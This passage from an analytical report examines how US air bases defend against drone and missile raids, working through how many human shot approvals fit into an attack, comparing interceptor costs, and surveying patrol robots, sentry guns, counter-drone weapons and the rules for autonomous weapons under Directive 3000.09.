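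Most of these sources have a stake in the answer. The Mitchell Institute is an affiliate of the Air & Space Forces Association, which advocates for the Air Force and publishes Air & Space Forces Magazine. The institute also published the paper by Ferris, a serving Air Force officer. RAND did its work under an agreement with the Department of the Air Force. The Associated Press and the Congressional Research Service documented the damage independently of these sources. But one would expect the Air Force's supporters to conclude that it needs more money and people, whether or not that is correct.

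Changing who has the authority to approve a shot could save time without changing what the machines decide. An operator who has to call a distant headquarters before firing may lose a minute that the base needs to defend itself. If the area air defense commander delegates that authority to the base in advance, a person there can approve the shot without making the call.

### How many approvals fit into an attack

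Most of these fears concern the Shahed, an Iranian drone that flies into its target and explodes. It travels at about 250 km/h (155 mph), according to the Mitchell Institute. In the institute's diagram of a layered defence, short-range weapons reach 3 to 5 miles from the base and an outer zone extends to 100 miles.

Suppose that one operator approves each engagement separately and takes 15 seconds each time, an assumed figure that allows for checking the track and the camera picture and making a decision. The table below shows how many approvals would fit between when the defenders see the first drone and when it arrives. The last column sets aside an assumed 30 seconds for identifying the first drone and for the last interceptor to reach its target.

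| Distance at first sighting | Time to arrival at 250 km/h | Approvals at 15 seconds each | Approvals with 30 seconds set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 70 seconds | 4 | 2 |
| 5 miles | 116 seconds | 7 | 5 |
| 100 miles | 39 minutes | 154 | 152 |

The distance at which a base first detects drones affects the time people have to decide far more than any other factor. At 3 miles, one careful operator can handle little more than a small group. At 100 miles, the same operator could handle a very large raid with time to spare, provided the base has weapons or interceptor drones with enough range to use the extra distance.

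People fall behind when many drones reach one place at once, so large totals can mislead. Ukraine reported shooting down 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defeating the Drones*. That is more than 1,000 a day, but one person taking 15 seconds to approve each shot could approve them all in less than four and a half hours a day. The Mitchell Institute reports that six weeks into the war, Iran could still carry out 60 to 90 drone attacks a day. If it sent 90 drones at a single base together, one operator would need 22 and a half minutes to approve every shot. Drones first seen at 5 miles would arrive long before then, so the base would need 13 operators working in parallel.

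A large base in wartime might be able to staff 13 operators, but they would need a way to avoid all choosing the same drone, and the base would have to keep them on duty around the clock for an attack that might last two minutes. Each round-the-clock seat takes 4.2 people, so 13 seats would take about 55, more than a small, scattered airfield could spare. Cutting each approval to five seconds would raise the number of drones one operator could handle at 5 miles from 7 to 23, but at that pace the operator may be doing little more than pressing a button.

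Turse's source described Iran's missiles as hypersonic, which usually means faster than five times the speed of sound. At that speed a missile covers the last 100 miles in about a minute and a half, enough time for six approvals, and the last 5 miles in less than five seconds, too little for even one. The crew may have more time than this, because high-flying ballistic missiles are visible from much farther away than low drones. Missiles also carry no people, and few friendly objects in the sky behave like them. Defending against missiles therefore requires faster decisions than defending against drones, and automating that defense is more acceptable.

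A small quadcopter flies at only about 50 km/h, but if attackers launch it from a truck half a mile from the runway, it arrives in 58 seconds. That leaves time for at most three approvals, even if the guards spot it as it takes off. The attackers in Spiderweb launched their drones from trucks near the bases, so a radar that detects drones 100 miles away would not have helped.

### What each shot costs

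By the Mitchell Institute's figures, a Shahed costs roughly $35,000 and a Patriot PAC-3 missile about $3.7 million, so one missile costs as much as 105 drones. Dahm gives a similar Patriot price of $3.8 million. The Shahed price is less certain. It is about $30,000 in a Harvard Kennedy School analysis cited in the Mitchell paper, which would raise the ratio to 123.

Production rates make the mismatch worse. The Harvard analysis estimated that Iran could build about 10,000 Shaheds a month, while the United States plans to raise PAC-3 production from around 600 a year to about 2,000. Firing one missile at each drone from a month's output would cost $37 billion, compared with $350 million for the drones, and use five years of missile production at the higher rate. The estimate of Iranian output looks high compared with the nearly 1,000 drones Iran fired in the first six weeks of war, according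 to the Mitchell paper. But even a tenth of the estimated output would require half a year's missile production every month, at the higher rate.

Cheaper defensive weapons reverse the cost ratio. A laser-guided rocket costs roughly $25,000, somewhat less than the drone it destroys. An interceptor drone of the kind Ukraine uses costs $1,000 to $2,500, so the attacker spends 14 to 35 times as much as the defender. The Mitchell paper takes both prices from news reports. The rocket price excludes the cost of flying the aircraft that US forces fire the rockets from, and neither price accounts for misses. If fewer than about 71 percent of the rockets hit, the defender spends more on rockets than the attacker spends on drones. Interceptor drones can miss much more often and still cost less than the drones they destroy. Even if only one in five hit, the most expensive would cost $12,500 for each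 drone destroyed.

How often interceptor drones hit their targets is less clear. According to the Mitchell paper, Ukraine defeats 90 percent of incoming drones and missiles with interceptor drones. But the article it cites is about the success rate of Ukraine's air defences as a whole, which also include guns, missiles, jamming and fighter aircraft. The interceptors are clearly useful, but that figure doesn't show how useful they are.

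Supply matters as well as price. Firing a $3.7 million missile to save an E-3 is worth the money, but not if the missiles then run out, as the official cited by Turse suggests they nearly have. Cheap effectors matter because a base can own hundreds of them.

An interceptor drone may cost about the same whether a person flies it, a person picks the target for it to chase, or it finds a target itself, so its price doesn't settle who should decide to fire. Some Ukrainian interceptors combine infrared, radar and AI with manual control.

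Cheap weapons may increase the pressure on the people who approve shots. A base with eight missiles needs at most eight approvals. If it has 200 interceptors, the number of targets it can engage may be limited by how fast the operator can approve shots, rather than by ammunition. Flying the interceptors by hand is slower still. An interceptor flying at 200 mph towards a Shahed 10 miles away takes about 100 seconds to reach it, and a pilot who steers it can do nothing else in that time. This is a good reason to let software steer. The operator could still choose the target, in 15 seconds, and move on to the next.

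When each shot costs millions of dollars, a commander has a financial reason to make sure the target is real and hostile before firing. A $1,000 interceptor removes that reason, but hitting the wrong aircraft does just as much harm.

### Buying time

Early warning does the most to keep people involved in the decision, at least against long-range drones. The Mitchell Institute says that 30 minutes of warning might let defenders gather their weapons against a raid, while 3 minutes "might barely provide enough time to take cover." If each approval takes 15 seconds, an operator could approve 120 engagements in 30 minutes but only 12 in 3 minutes.

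Long warning is hard to get because the Earth's curve hides distant, low-flying drones from radars on the ground. By the standard formula, a radar on a 10-metre mast over flat ground can detect a drone at an altitude of 100 metres from about 34 miles away. Hills or buildings shorten that range. At 250 km/h, the drone would cover the distance in 13 minutes, enough time for about 50 approvals. To detect drones farther away, a base needs sensors well beyond its fence or on aircraft. Ukraine has put sensors hundreds of miles from its air bases, including microphones that pick up the noise of a Shahed's engine, and uses the warning to send up fighters or interceptor drones.

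Sensors are also attractive targets. The Associated Press found that Iran at first concentrated on hangars and the systems that detect incoming strikes, which cleared the way for later attacks. In March a small Iranian drone destroyed an air defence radar in Iraq, and Iran destroyed a larger one in Jordan. The E-3 lost at Prince Sultan was an early-warning aircraft. A base that expects 39 minutes of warning must also be able to respond with only two, so it would need spare sensors, spread well apart, and people who have practised for the shorter warning.

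Attacking launch sites and factories can reduce how many drones arrive. On March 25 the head of Central Command said that Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90 percent since the start of the war, and that US forces had damaged or destroyed over two-thirds of Iran's missile, drone and naval production sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Forces at Saudi Air Base Suffer Iranian Attack*. Two days later Iran hit the E-3. The strikes may well have prevented many other losses, but bases could still face large raids. If strikes cut a raid from 90 drones to nine, two operators could approve every shot at 5 miles instead of 13. Planners also have hours or days to choose a factory as a target, so these strikes are among the least hurried uses of force in defending a base, although factories, unlike drones, usually have people in them.

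### Surviving the hits

Shelters, nets and decoys reduce the damage from a late or missed decision, although they don't give an operator more time to decide. Suppose that 50 drones attack, and that a defence requiring human approval stops 40 of them while an automated one stops 47. Automation then prevents seven more hits. If nets and shelters make four out of five of those hits harmless, only one or two would have done damage, so the case for automating the decision is weaker.

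Air Force leaders disagree with many outside analysts about shelters. In Breaking Defense's *USAF Chief Wilsbach on hardened shelters, T-7 flight and F-35 delays* (2026), Wilsbach argued that any shelter less than 100 feet underground can be destroyed and that the money is better spent on weapons that defeat the attack. He also said that "the shelter doesn't go anywhere." Rogoway sees the loss of the E-3 as proof of a "dire need" for hardened structures and notes that America's most capable adversaries are spending heavily on them.

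Wilsbach's objection is strongest for accurate ballistic missiles with large warheads and less convincing for drones. A Shahed carries 20 to 50 kilograms of explosive, and much of the danger to a parked aircraft comes from fragments and fire after a nearby explosion. A shelter that stops fragments forces the enemy to score a direct hit or use a scarcer weapon. Such shelters would be easier to provide for fighters than for aircraft the size of an E-3.

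There is little disagreement about the value of nets. Wilsbach said they work and are very cheap, and gave the example of keeping a drone that costs a few hundred dollars away from a $2 billion aircraft. Nets won't stop a ballistic missile, but they are most useful against small drones launched from just outside the fence, where early warning helps least and a person has perhaps a minute to act.

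Decoys and camouflage make an attacker waste some shots. If the attacker cannot tell ten real aircraft from ten good copies, about half the drones aimed at them will hit copies. Decoys and camouflage help less if the attacker has recent satellite pictures or someone watching the base, and Rogoway thinks Iran probably had access to both.

Dispersing aircraft around a base means that one explosion destroys fewer of them, though Iran still hit an E-3 parked on an isolated taxiway at Prince Sultan. Spreading them over several bases may also divide the attack. If 90 drones were split evenly among nine bases, each base would face ten, which two operators could handle at 5 miles. But the enemy could send all 90 to one base, and each small base needs its own sensors, weapons and trained staff. Aziz warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine that without local defences, dispersal simply gives the enemy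 more targets. Dispersal may also increase the demand for automation, because a small airfield has fewer people to approve shots.

The military can also move its forces farther from the attacker. Two officials in the region told the Associated Press that the United States had moved many of its assets out of the Persian Gulf. Distance adds warning time and puts aircraft out of range of some drones. But the aircraft must then fly farther to the fighting, and the Air Force can't use the foreign base for the purpose it was built to serve.

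### One approval for many drones

Directive 3000.09 allows the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a particular group of targets, so the operator doesn't have to approve each drone separately. If the operator spends 30 seconds checking each group of ten drones flying together from the same direction, a raid of 90 drones takes nine approvals, or four and a half minutes. The base would need to detect the raid about 12 miles away. Separate 15-second approvals for each drone would require detection at 58 miles, well beyond the range at which a ground radar is likely to detect low-flying drones.

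High-power microwaves and jammers can let people make one decision for many drones instead of deciding on each separately. A jammer, for example, may affect every drone that uses a certain frequency. Both kinds of weapon have a short range and can also disrupt the base's own electronics. A jammer may not affect a drone that flies to stored coordinates without a radio link.

Group approval is risky because one member of the group may not belong there, such as a drone from the base flying home among the attackers. A mistake is more likely if the drones approach from several directions, because the operator has to trust the software that sorted the tracks into groups.

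The Mitchell Institute proposes that software label each track as crewed or uncrewed. A commander who knows that an unidentified aircraft has nobody aboard can shoot sooner, since the worst outcome in the air is a lost drone. This would speed up urgent decisions and reserve human attention for those that could kill a crew, but it works only if the labels are correct. US Central Command reported that friendly fire destroyed three F-15Es over Kuwait on March 2, while the Congressional Research Service lists only one F-15E destroyed over Iran. The episode shows how much damage a wrong identification can do in a crowded sky, but it isn't evidence for or against automation because Central Command's account doesn't give the cause.

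The Mitchell Institute says only that full autonomy "may be required" when large numbers of drones arrive together with ballistic and cruise missiles. The arithmetic roughly supports this. A few trained people have enough time to handle a Shahed raid seen from 12 miles or more if they can approve targets in groups. They may not have enough time against a salvo of fast missiles, or a mass of drones that the base first sees at 3 miles. A commander would then have to choose before the attack between letting the weapons fire by themselves and accepting that more of the attackers will get through.

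## Which machines already guard air bases, and what do they decide?

Machines at air bases already do much of the detecting, tracking and aiming. There is much less public evidence that they choose their own targets, and most of it concerns guns that shoot at rockets and mortar shells. The patrol robots that the US Air Force has announced carry sensors, not weapons. Many of the newer counter-drone weapons are still being tested, and the Air Force has done no more than ask companies about some of the most autonomous ones.

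The Air Force often puts questions to industry in published requests for information, which are market research and don't commit anyone to buying anything. The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program goes further, usually paying a small company for a feasibility study in Phase I and a prototype in Phase II. In Phase III, the company looks for military or commercial customers. A company can complete Phase II without any base ever using its machine.

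### Robots on patrol

Four patrol robots passed a trial at the US Army's biggest munitions depot, in Nevada, in 2004 and 2005. *USAF Expeditionary Security Operations 2040* (Allen, 2014) describes the robot, the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System (MDARS), which is somewhat larger than a quad bike. The four vehicles drove 10,000 miles in 2,000 hours. They patrolled on random routes, steered around obstacles and looked for intruders, and an operator could take over with a joystick.

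One MDARS control station could run up to 16 vehicles. If one person could watch all of them, staffing the station around the clock would take 4.2 people, compared with about 134 for 16 two-person patrols. This comparison overstates the staff saved, because someone still has to investigate when a robot finds an intruder, and several robots may raise alarms at once. MDARS performed the first step of the kill chain and left decisions about force to guards.

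Arming such a vehicle takes little mechanical change. The developers of a follow-on program, MDARS II, wanted vehicles that could also carry "less lethal" weapons. When Allen wrote, Israel was using a robot vehicle called Guardium, which had sensors and a loudspeaker, along the Gaza fence. The design left room for a remotely operated gun, and the next model was to have a weapon on top. Adding a gun would bring such a vehicle under Directive 3000.09, even if a person fired every shot.

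The Air Force's best-known patrol robots are four-legged machines from Ghost Robotics. Around the end of 2020, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the security forces squadron at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida would be the first US military unit to use these robot dogs to patrol "semi-autonomously". The word refers to how the robots move, not to semi-autonomous weapons. The report described a plan, so it is poor evidence of what the dogs do at Tyndall today.

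Practice probably varies from base to base. In 2024, according to Aragon's *Security forces deploy new sUAS technologies*, the Air Force Security Forces Center was buying drones only for units in war zones. The center advises bases at home on unmanned systems, including robot dogs, but those bases choose and buy their own. One drone the center bought, the Teal 2, weighs less than three pounds and lets a patrol see about 5 kilometres ahead. This gives guards more time to decide, but the drone carries out none of the later steps itself.

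Knightscope, which makes wheeled security robots, won a Phase I Air Force contract in January 2025 to assess current security measures, evaluate threats and propose improvements. The contract did not require a robot to patrol a base, although *Autonomous Security Robots to Strengthen U.S. Air Force Base Protection* (Macey, 2025) presents it as a boost to base security. The company's K5 robot moves by itself and looks for anomalies, while people monitor it remotely.

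### Sentry guns abroad

Other countries have gone further and put guns on fixed posts. South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea, has a machine gun and cameras, and can detect and track a person. Published accounts differ on whether it can fire without human approval, and a company spokesman said in 2010 that it could not. Israel has placed remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza border. Sensors help find a target, but a soldier in a control room watches the video and fires the gun.

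In 2015 the BBC reported that the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun made by the South Korean company DoDAAM, was guarding three air bases in the United Arab Emirates. A DoDAAM engineer told the BBC that the original version could fire by itself, but that every customer had asked for safeguards. An operator therefore had to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give permission to shoot.

Both claims appear to come from the company, which was selling the guns. They are weaker evidence than a purchase contract or a statement from the Emirati air force, and they describe the situation in 2015. If the engineer's account is right, the customers wanted less autonomy than the manufacturer could supply, and human approval depends on a feature that the manufacturer added and could presumably remove.

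### Guns against rockets and mortars

Insurgents in Iraq fired so many rockets and mortar shells at bases that the US military adapted a naval gun to shoot them down. The adapted gun, called the Centurion C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) system, is a radar-directed cannon with six barrels. A mortar shell usually lands less than a minute after firing, so the system has to detect it, track it, predict its path and aim within seconds. Rockets and mortar shells, like missiles, are easier to identify than drones. The main danger is that the gun's own shells could hit a friendly aircraft or fall on people nearby. The shells self-destruct in the air to reduce the risk to people on the ground.

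It is less clear who authorises C-RAM to fire. Allen writes that it defends a base "autonomously". That could mean that the gun fires unless its crew stops it, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It could also mean only that someone has to approve the target and the gun does everything else by itself, which would make it semi-autonomous.

According to Allen, C-RAM shot down about 70 percent of incoming fire in Iraq and Afghanistan. The figure presumably leaves out shells that landed where there was no gun. Each system protects an area only a little over a kilometre across, so a 3-kilometre runway would need about three along its length. Allen thought a 30 percent failure rate was tolerable only because insurgents aimed badly, and would be too high against precise weapons.

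Allen also describes two alternatives. The German Skyshield gun fires shells that release a cloud of small projectiles in the target's path, so it can hit targets farther away with less ammunition. Israel's Iron Dome uses missiles and covers a zone of about 70 kilometres. US and Israeli officials put its success rate at 80 to 85 percent in 2012, though their governments had paid for the system.

The Army still uses C-RAM. Its rounds cost $80.70 each, according to Altman and Rogoway (2026) in *U.S. Air Force Seeks Anti-Aircraft Guns To Protect Its Overseas Bases*. The system fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so a two-second burst uses 150 rounds and costs about $12,100. That is roughly a third of the price of a $35,000 Shahed drone, so the defender can fire two bursts at each drone and still spend less than the attacker.

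Altman and Rogoway write that the Air Force has no ground-based air defences of this kind. In September 2026 it asked companies about a medium-calibre gun that it could fly to overseas bases and use against drones and subsonic cruise missiles. So far it has only requested information. It wants to compare guns partly by the chance that a salvo destroys the target, which is a more useful measure than the chance for a single round. The Air Force has also asked for about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2027 for the missile defence version of its Air Base Air Defense Systems.

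### The Point Defense Battle Lab

The Point Defense Battle Lab at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota is the Air Force's main effort to work out how its home bases should stop small drones. In January 2026, Air Combat Command, which oversees the service's fighter units, chose the base's 319th Reconnaissance Wing to lead the lab. A Kansas Air National Guard wing supports it. The lab develops tactics and procedures and depends on companies to bring the equipment.

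The lab planned at least one exercise a month in 2026, including five between July and October with weapons that physically destroy drones. It will use the lessons to write a standard operating procedure for every Air Force installation in the United States, with a first version due by the end of the year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Battle Lab’ to Produce SOPs for Air Base Counter-Drone Defense*. No results from those five exercises appear to be public, so it is too early to say which weapons worked.

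Some of the lab's work doesn't involve weapons. Root's *Kansas, North Dakota Battle Labs Evaluate Passive Defense Against sUAS* (2026) describes an exercise in Florida in March and April in which airmen flew more than 300 drone sorties to test camouflage and other passive defences, and nobody shot anything down. The lab also trains airmen to fly as mock attackers. A defence that has faced only predictable targets may do much worse against a pilot who is trying to get through. DVIDS's *Point Defense Battle Lab holds red air Small UAS competition* (2026) describes an April contest in which the airmen flew a search course, a set of waypoints and a course of quick manoeuvres.

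In March 2026 the Point Defense Battle Lab published two requests for information. In the first, *Request for Information (RFI) for C-sUAS and sUAS Solutions*, the lab seeks sensors that can detect and track every kind of drone up to 20 pounds from at least 2 kilometres away. The software should classify tracks by itself, separating small drones from birds and other objects, and may label any it can't classify "unknown air tracks". It should also pass its data quickly to the systems that aim weapons.

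The software would therefore perform the first two steps of the kill chain but only part of the third, because it would not determine whether a drone is hostile. The lab also wants the sensors to work with friend-or-foe identification, which recognizes friendly aircraft by their coded replies. A hobbyist's drone would not send a coded reply either, so a missing reply would not show that a drone was hostile.

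The 2-kilometre minimum leaves a person little time to approve a shot. By the lab's figures, the largest drones in this group fly at up to 90 knots (167 km/h) and would cover that distance in 43 seconds. If identification and the interceptor's flight take 30 seconds, that leaves 13, less than the 15 seconds assumed earlier for one careful approval. The slowest drones, at 25 knots, take about two and a half minutes, which leaves time for eight approvals. The lab prefers longer ranges, and every extra kilometre adds at least 21 seconds. A base that buys only the minimum may have to automate the decision or shoot with hardly any check.

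### Software that advises the commander

Some new software advises commanders but does not control weapons. The Air Force recently agreed to spend up to $2 million more, through early 2028, on a prototype from the company Base Operations. The software compares drone sightings at different bases and looks for patterns, such as a flight that resembles earlier suspicious ones. It gives the commander a recommendation with reasons, according to Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*.

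It would replace work done largely by hand. The company's chief executive, Cory Siskind, said airmen log sightings in a spreadsheet and turn them into a slide for their commander every day. Under an earlier arrangement, someone sent the data to an agency and waited two months for the analysis. Siskind has a product to sell, but the description suggests that many bases could gain a lot from automation long before they let software choose targets. Another company, Picogrid, is developing software to combine data from different sensors in one system. AFWERX (2026), the Air Force's innovation arm, credits the software with cutting the time needed to connect new equipment from months to days or hours.

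Such advice can still influence who gets shot at. If the software marks a flight as safe to ignore, the commander may never look at that flight. If the software recommends escalation during an attack, the commander may have no time to question the recommendation.

The Air Force is also looking at automating more of the response. Its M-FAT research program would use AI, combined sensor data and automated decision-making to detect, track and neutralise swarms, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force approaches industry for electronic and cyber warfare* (2025). The Air Force Research Laboratory has separately asked about automated counter-drone systems for fixed sites, as Shephard Media's *US Air Force is eyeing cost-effective automated counter-drone solutions* reports. Neither effort shows that the Air Force has decided to remove the operator, because "automated decision-making"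 could mean anything from recommending a jammer to firing without approval.

### Automated gun stations

The lab's other request, the Point Defense Battle Lab's *Request for Information (RFI) for C-sUAS Kinetic Hard-Kill Solutions*, lists six types of weapon:

- launchers for laser-guided rockets
- 30mm guns whose shells burst near the target
- small-calibre automated gun stations
- autonomous interceptor drones
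- lasers
- high-power microwave weapons

The title calls all of these "kinetic", although lasers and microwaves are non-kinetic. The lab wants weapons that need minimal training and that four people or fewer can set up within two hours. The lab does not say who should approve a shot.

For the gun stations, the lab asks for "C-UAS fire control", meaning a system that works out where to aim at a drone. Machines do this better than people because a small drone is hard to hit and may change direction. But "automated" can describe a gun that aims itself and waits for someone to press a button, or one that also fires, and the lab's wording fits both.

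US Northern Command, which defends the United States, tested shotgun-based systems and interceptor drones in Arizona in September 2026. At least 20 companies took part in the exercise, Falcon Peak 26.2, and had between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept drones, according to Vincent (2026), in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*. A gun called the Genesis Arms Gen-12 SBM shot down at least one drone, as a photograph in Vincent (2026), in *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*, records. Without the number of attempts, this is weak evidence of how well the gun works.

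The exercise took place in open desert. Northern Command's director of operations, Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, expects collateral damage to be a major concern in the next exercise, which will be in a city. Many US air bases are near towns, so a gun that works well in the desert may be unusable there.

Companies in the exercise had to feed their sensor and targeting data into Lattice, Anduril's command software. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force has chosen Lattice for this purpose under an $87 million contract. If many bases adopt it, changes to Lattice could affect how guns and interceptors from many manufacturers receive their targets. Bondar and Mande's case for regulating the software as well as the weapon would then be more urgent.

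### Interceptor drones

The United States has used Coyote interceptor drones to protect overseas bases for years, with strong results according to Altman and Rogoway. Newer projects are mainly meant to lower prices and reduce the operator's work. In July 2026 the Air Force asked small companies for a base-defence interceptor that costs less than $6,000 per engagement and works at ranges of 800 metres to 5 kilometres. The summary of the U.S. Air Force's *Very Low-Cost Kinetic Defeat for C-sUAS* (2026) calls for "autonomous fire-and-forget terminal guidance", which means the weapon must find its own way to the target after launch.

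That requirement covers the end of the engagement but doesn't specify whether the operator or the interceptor selects the target drone, which determines whether the weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. Fire-and-forget guidance also makes the decision to launch more important, because an operator who no longer steers the interceptor may be unable to call it back if the target turns out to be friendly.

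Official descriptions may reveal little about what a machine decides, as an Air Force trial in April 2026 shows. Special warfare airmen in Arizona connected a commercial interceptor to a portable counter-drone system. In *Air Force Special Warfare employs Kinetic Interceptor in counter-UAS proof of concept*, Bridgers-Matos writes that "the system then cued the interceptor to launch, track, and engage" a target drone, but doesn't mention who approved the launch. An airman may have pressed a button, or the software may have gone straight from tracking to launching.

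The trial was for small teams working away from a base, who have few people to spare and want "a high degree of autonomy". Small airfields also have few people to spare, so the same equipment could appeal to those who run them.

Some Air Force units want much simpler tools. Defense Daily's *Who's USAF Gonna Call?* reports that the wing securing overseas airlift locations wants to buy 54 systems, including 18 wearable drone detectors and 18 handheld jammers. A person chooses which drone to jam, points the jammer and triggers it. The detector can warn of drones up to 7 kilometres away, so the unit gets much of the benefit of automated detection while a person controls the use of force.

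### Lasers and microwaves

In October 2026 the Pentagon named four weapons for a one-year trial at bases in the United States. Three are lasers: AeroVironment's Palletized High-Energy Laser, Kord's Firefly and Boeing's Compact Laser Weapon System. The fourth, Epirus' Leonidas, uses high-power microwaves. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, reports that service members will operate and maintain the weapons. That doesn't establish whether they will approve each shot or supervise a weapon that fires by itself.

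The locations are uncertain. In May the War Department's *Site Selections Announced for Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Program* said five installations would take part. In August the task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, gave reporters a list of four, which dropped two of the original sites and added another. Two Air Force bases, Grand Forks and Whiteman in Missouri, are on both lists. The Pentagon has not said which weapon each site will get.

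Ross told reporters that the science behind some of these weapons works but the military still has to "figure out how to use them successfully", according to Janes. Earlier programs are a reason for caution. Allen says the United States and Israel spent ten years and $300 million on a laser to destroy rockets and shells, then abandoned it because it was too bulky, too expensive and unlikely to do well in battle.

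Lasers and microwaves cost very little to fire and leave no unexploded shells on the ground, but Ross is sceptical of judging them by the cost of each shot. In his example, a system that costs $6 million to buy would have to stop 1,000 drones before it became cheaper than using a $6,000 interceptor on each, even if its own shots were free. Siskind says that, according to Northern Command's leader, US military installations have one or two drone incursions a day in total. That is 365 to 730 a year across the whole country, and guards would shoot at only some of those drones. A laser at one base in the US might therefore never save enough on interceptors to cover its price, although one at a base that Iran attacks regularly could.

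### A swarm from a cargo aircraft

In September 2026 the Air Force asked small companies for "a rapidly deployable swarm for base security", according to Defense News. Cargo aircraft would carry the drones to a base and release them. Companies had until October 21 to apply. Private companies have already used AI to coordinate several drones, so the Air Force considers the basic idea proven and skipped Phase I. The contracts would pay for prototypes, so the swarm is not yet in service or on trial at any base.

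The Air Force wants the same drones to give transport aircraft their own surveillance, help protect them in dangerous airspace and guard the forward bases they fly from. Cargo aircraft have launched drones before, and in 2021 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used a C-130 transport to recover one in mid-air.

The Air Force requires the drones to watch a perimeter with visual and thermal sensors. Once the drones are released, the software must bring them into a coordinated pattern and have them "autonomously execute a perimeter defense monitoring route". It must also work with secure, encrypted military communications.

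Such a swarm could be useful without any weapons. Suppose eight evenly spaced drones circle a base's 20-kilometre perimeter at 50 km/h. Each drone completes a circuit in 24 minutes, so one passes any given point every three minutes. A person walking at 5 km/h would get at most about 250 metres past the fence between passes. At a newly occupied airfield with no fence sensors, troops could set up this patrol much faster than they could install cameras, although they would need spare drones to replace those that landed to recharge.

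The Air Force is much vaguer about defending. Companies must demonstrate that the swarm can "autonomously monitor and defend a designated perimeter", but the only equipment mentioned for this task is the sensors. In the passages that Defense News quotes, the Air Force names no weapon. It doesn't say whether the drones should stop people, vehicles or other drones, and it doesn't require a person to approve the use of force. The full solicitation may address these points.

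"Defend" could mean only finding intruders and alerting the guards. The other uses the Air Force suggests support this reading, since none of them needs a weapon. They include searching for disaster survivors, watching borders and flying into hurricanes. But the Air Force also wants the drones to help cargo aircraft protect themselves, which probably takes more than a camera. Defense News takes the broader view and writes that the swarm would autonomously defend bases and parked aircraft from attack.

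The surveillance reading fits the quoted requirements better, but a drone that can find and follow another drone may also be able to ram it. Directive 3000.09 would cover the swarm only if it were meant to attack. The secure communications would let a person approve each attack, but they don't guarantee that anyone would.

The summary of the U.S. Army's July 2026 request, *Asymmetric Collaborative Counter Swarm*, calls for AI that controls a swarm of small drones defending an area against a larger enemy swarm. The software would run on the drones, which would plan together and take "optimal defensive actions". The swarm would target other drones, so a mistake would be less likely to kill someone than if it acted against people at a fence.

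### The systems compared

The table is current as of early December 2026, except where it shows an earlier date. "Not stated" means it is unclear from the published description who authorises force.

| System | Status | What the machine does | Force | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDARS patrol vehicle | Army trial, 2004–05 | Patrols and detects | None | Guards decide and respond |
| Robot dogs at Tyndall | Planned around 2020; current use unclear | Patrol and detect | None | Guards decide and respond |
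| Knightscope robots | Study contract, 2025 | Patrol and detect | None | People monitor remotely |
| SGR-A1 | Developed for South Korea's border | Detects, tracks and aims | Lethal, kinetic | Soldier approves, according to the maker; accounts differ |
| Super aEgis II | Reported at Emirati air bases, 2015 | Detects, tracks and aims | Lethal, kinetic | Operator unlocks the gun and approves, according to the maker |
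| Israel's remote gun stations | Used on the Gaza border | Help find targets | Lethal, kinetic | Soldier fires remotely |
| C-RAM | In service with the Army | Detects, tracks, aims and fires | Kinetic, against rockets and shells | Not stated |
| Coyote interceptor | In service | Flies to and destroys drones | Kinetic, against drones | Not stated |
| Automated gun stations | Requested by the Battle Lab | Aim; may also fire | Kinetic, against drones | Not stated |
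| Interceptor under $6,000 | Prototype requested | Guides itself to the target | Kinetic, against drones | Not stated |
| Three lasers and Leonidas | Chosen for a one-year trial | Disable or destroy drones | Non-kinetic, against drones | Service members operate them; approval of each shot not stated |
| Handheld jammers | Wanted by an airlift security wing | Disrupt a drone's signals | Non-kinetic, against drones | Person chooses, aims and triggers |
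| Base Operations software | Prototype | Sorts sightings and recommends action | None | Commander decides |
| Swarm from cargo aircraft | Prototype requested | Monitors a perimeter; "defend" left undefined | None named in the quoted passages | Not stated in the quoted passages |

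## What do US rules allow a base's weapons to do on their own?

US policy allows a base to use a gun that picks out incoming drones and fires at them by itself, as long as an operator can stop it. The Air Force does not need special approval from the Pentagon's top officials if the gun is for defence against a sudden or massed attack, but it does need that approval for a weapon that picks out people as targets. Inside the United States, a separate law limits when a base may act against a drone at all.

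### What "human judgment" requires

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit such weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive in November 2012. The Pentagon amended it in 2017 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. Under both the 2012 and 2023 versions, a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

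The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. In a March paper on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that the rule does not require a human in the loop. A commander exercises judgment by studying the airspace around a base, deciding that a gun can operate safely that night and having the crew switch it on, even if the gun then chooses every drone it shoots at.

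This flexibility makes sense because a mortar shell in flight and a person at the fence call for different checks. But it also makes the standard hard to violate, because the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many guns one operator may watch.

Other rules can be stricter than the directive. Anyone who authorises or operates one of these weapons must follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when troops may use force. Those orders can require a person to approve each shot, even from a weapon that could fire alone. According to NDTV, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This statement describes current practice, which the department could change without breaking the directive, and it covers only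 AI. Some autonomous weapons will not use AI, according to an official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). A radar-directed gun that follows fixed rules may be one of them.

### What the tests must establish

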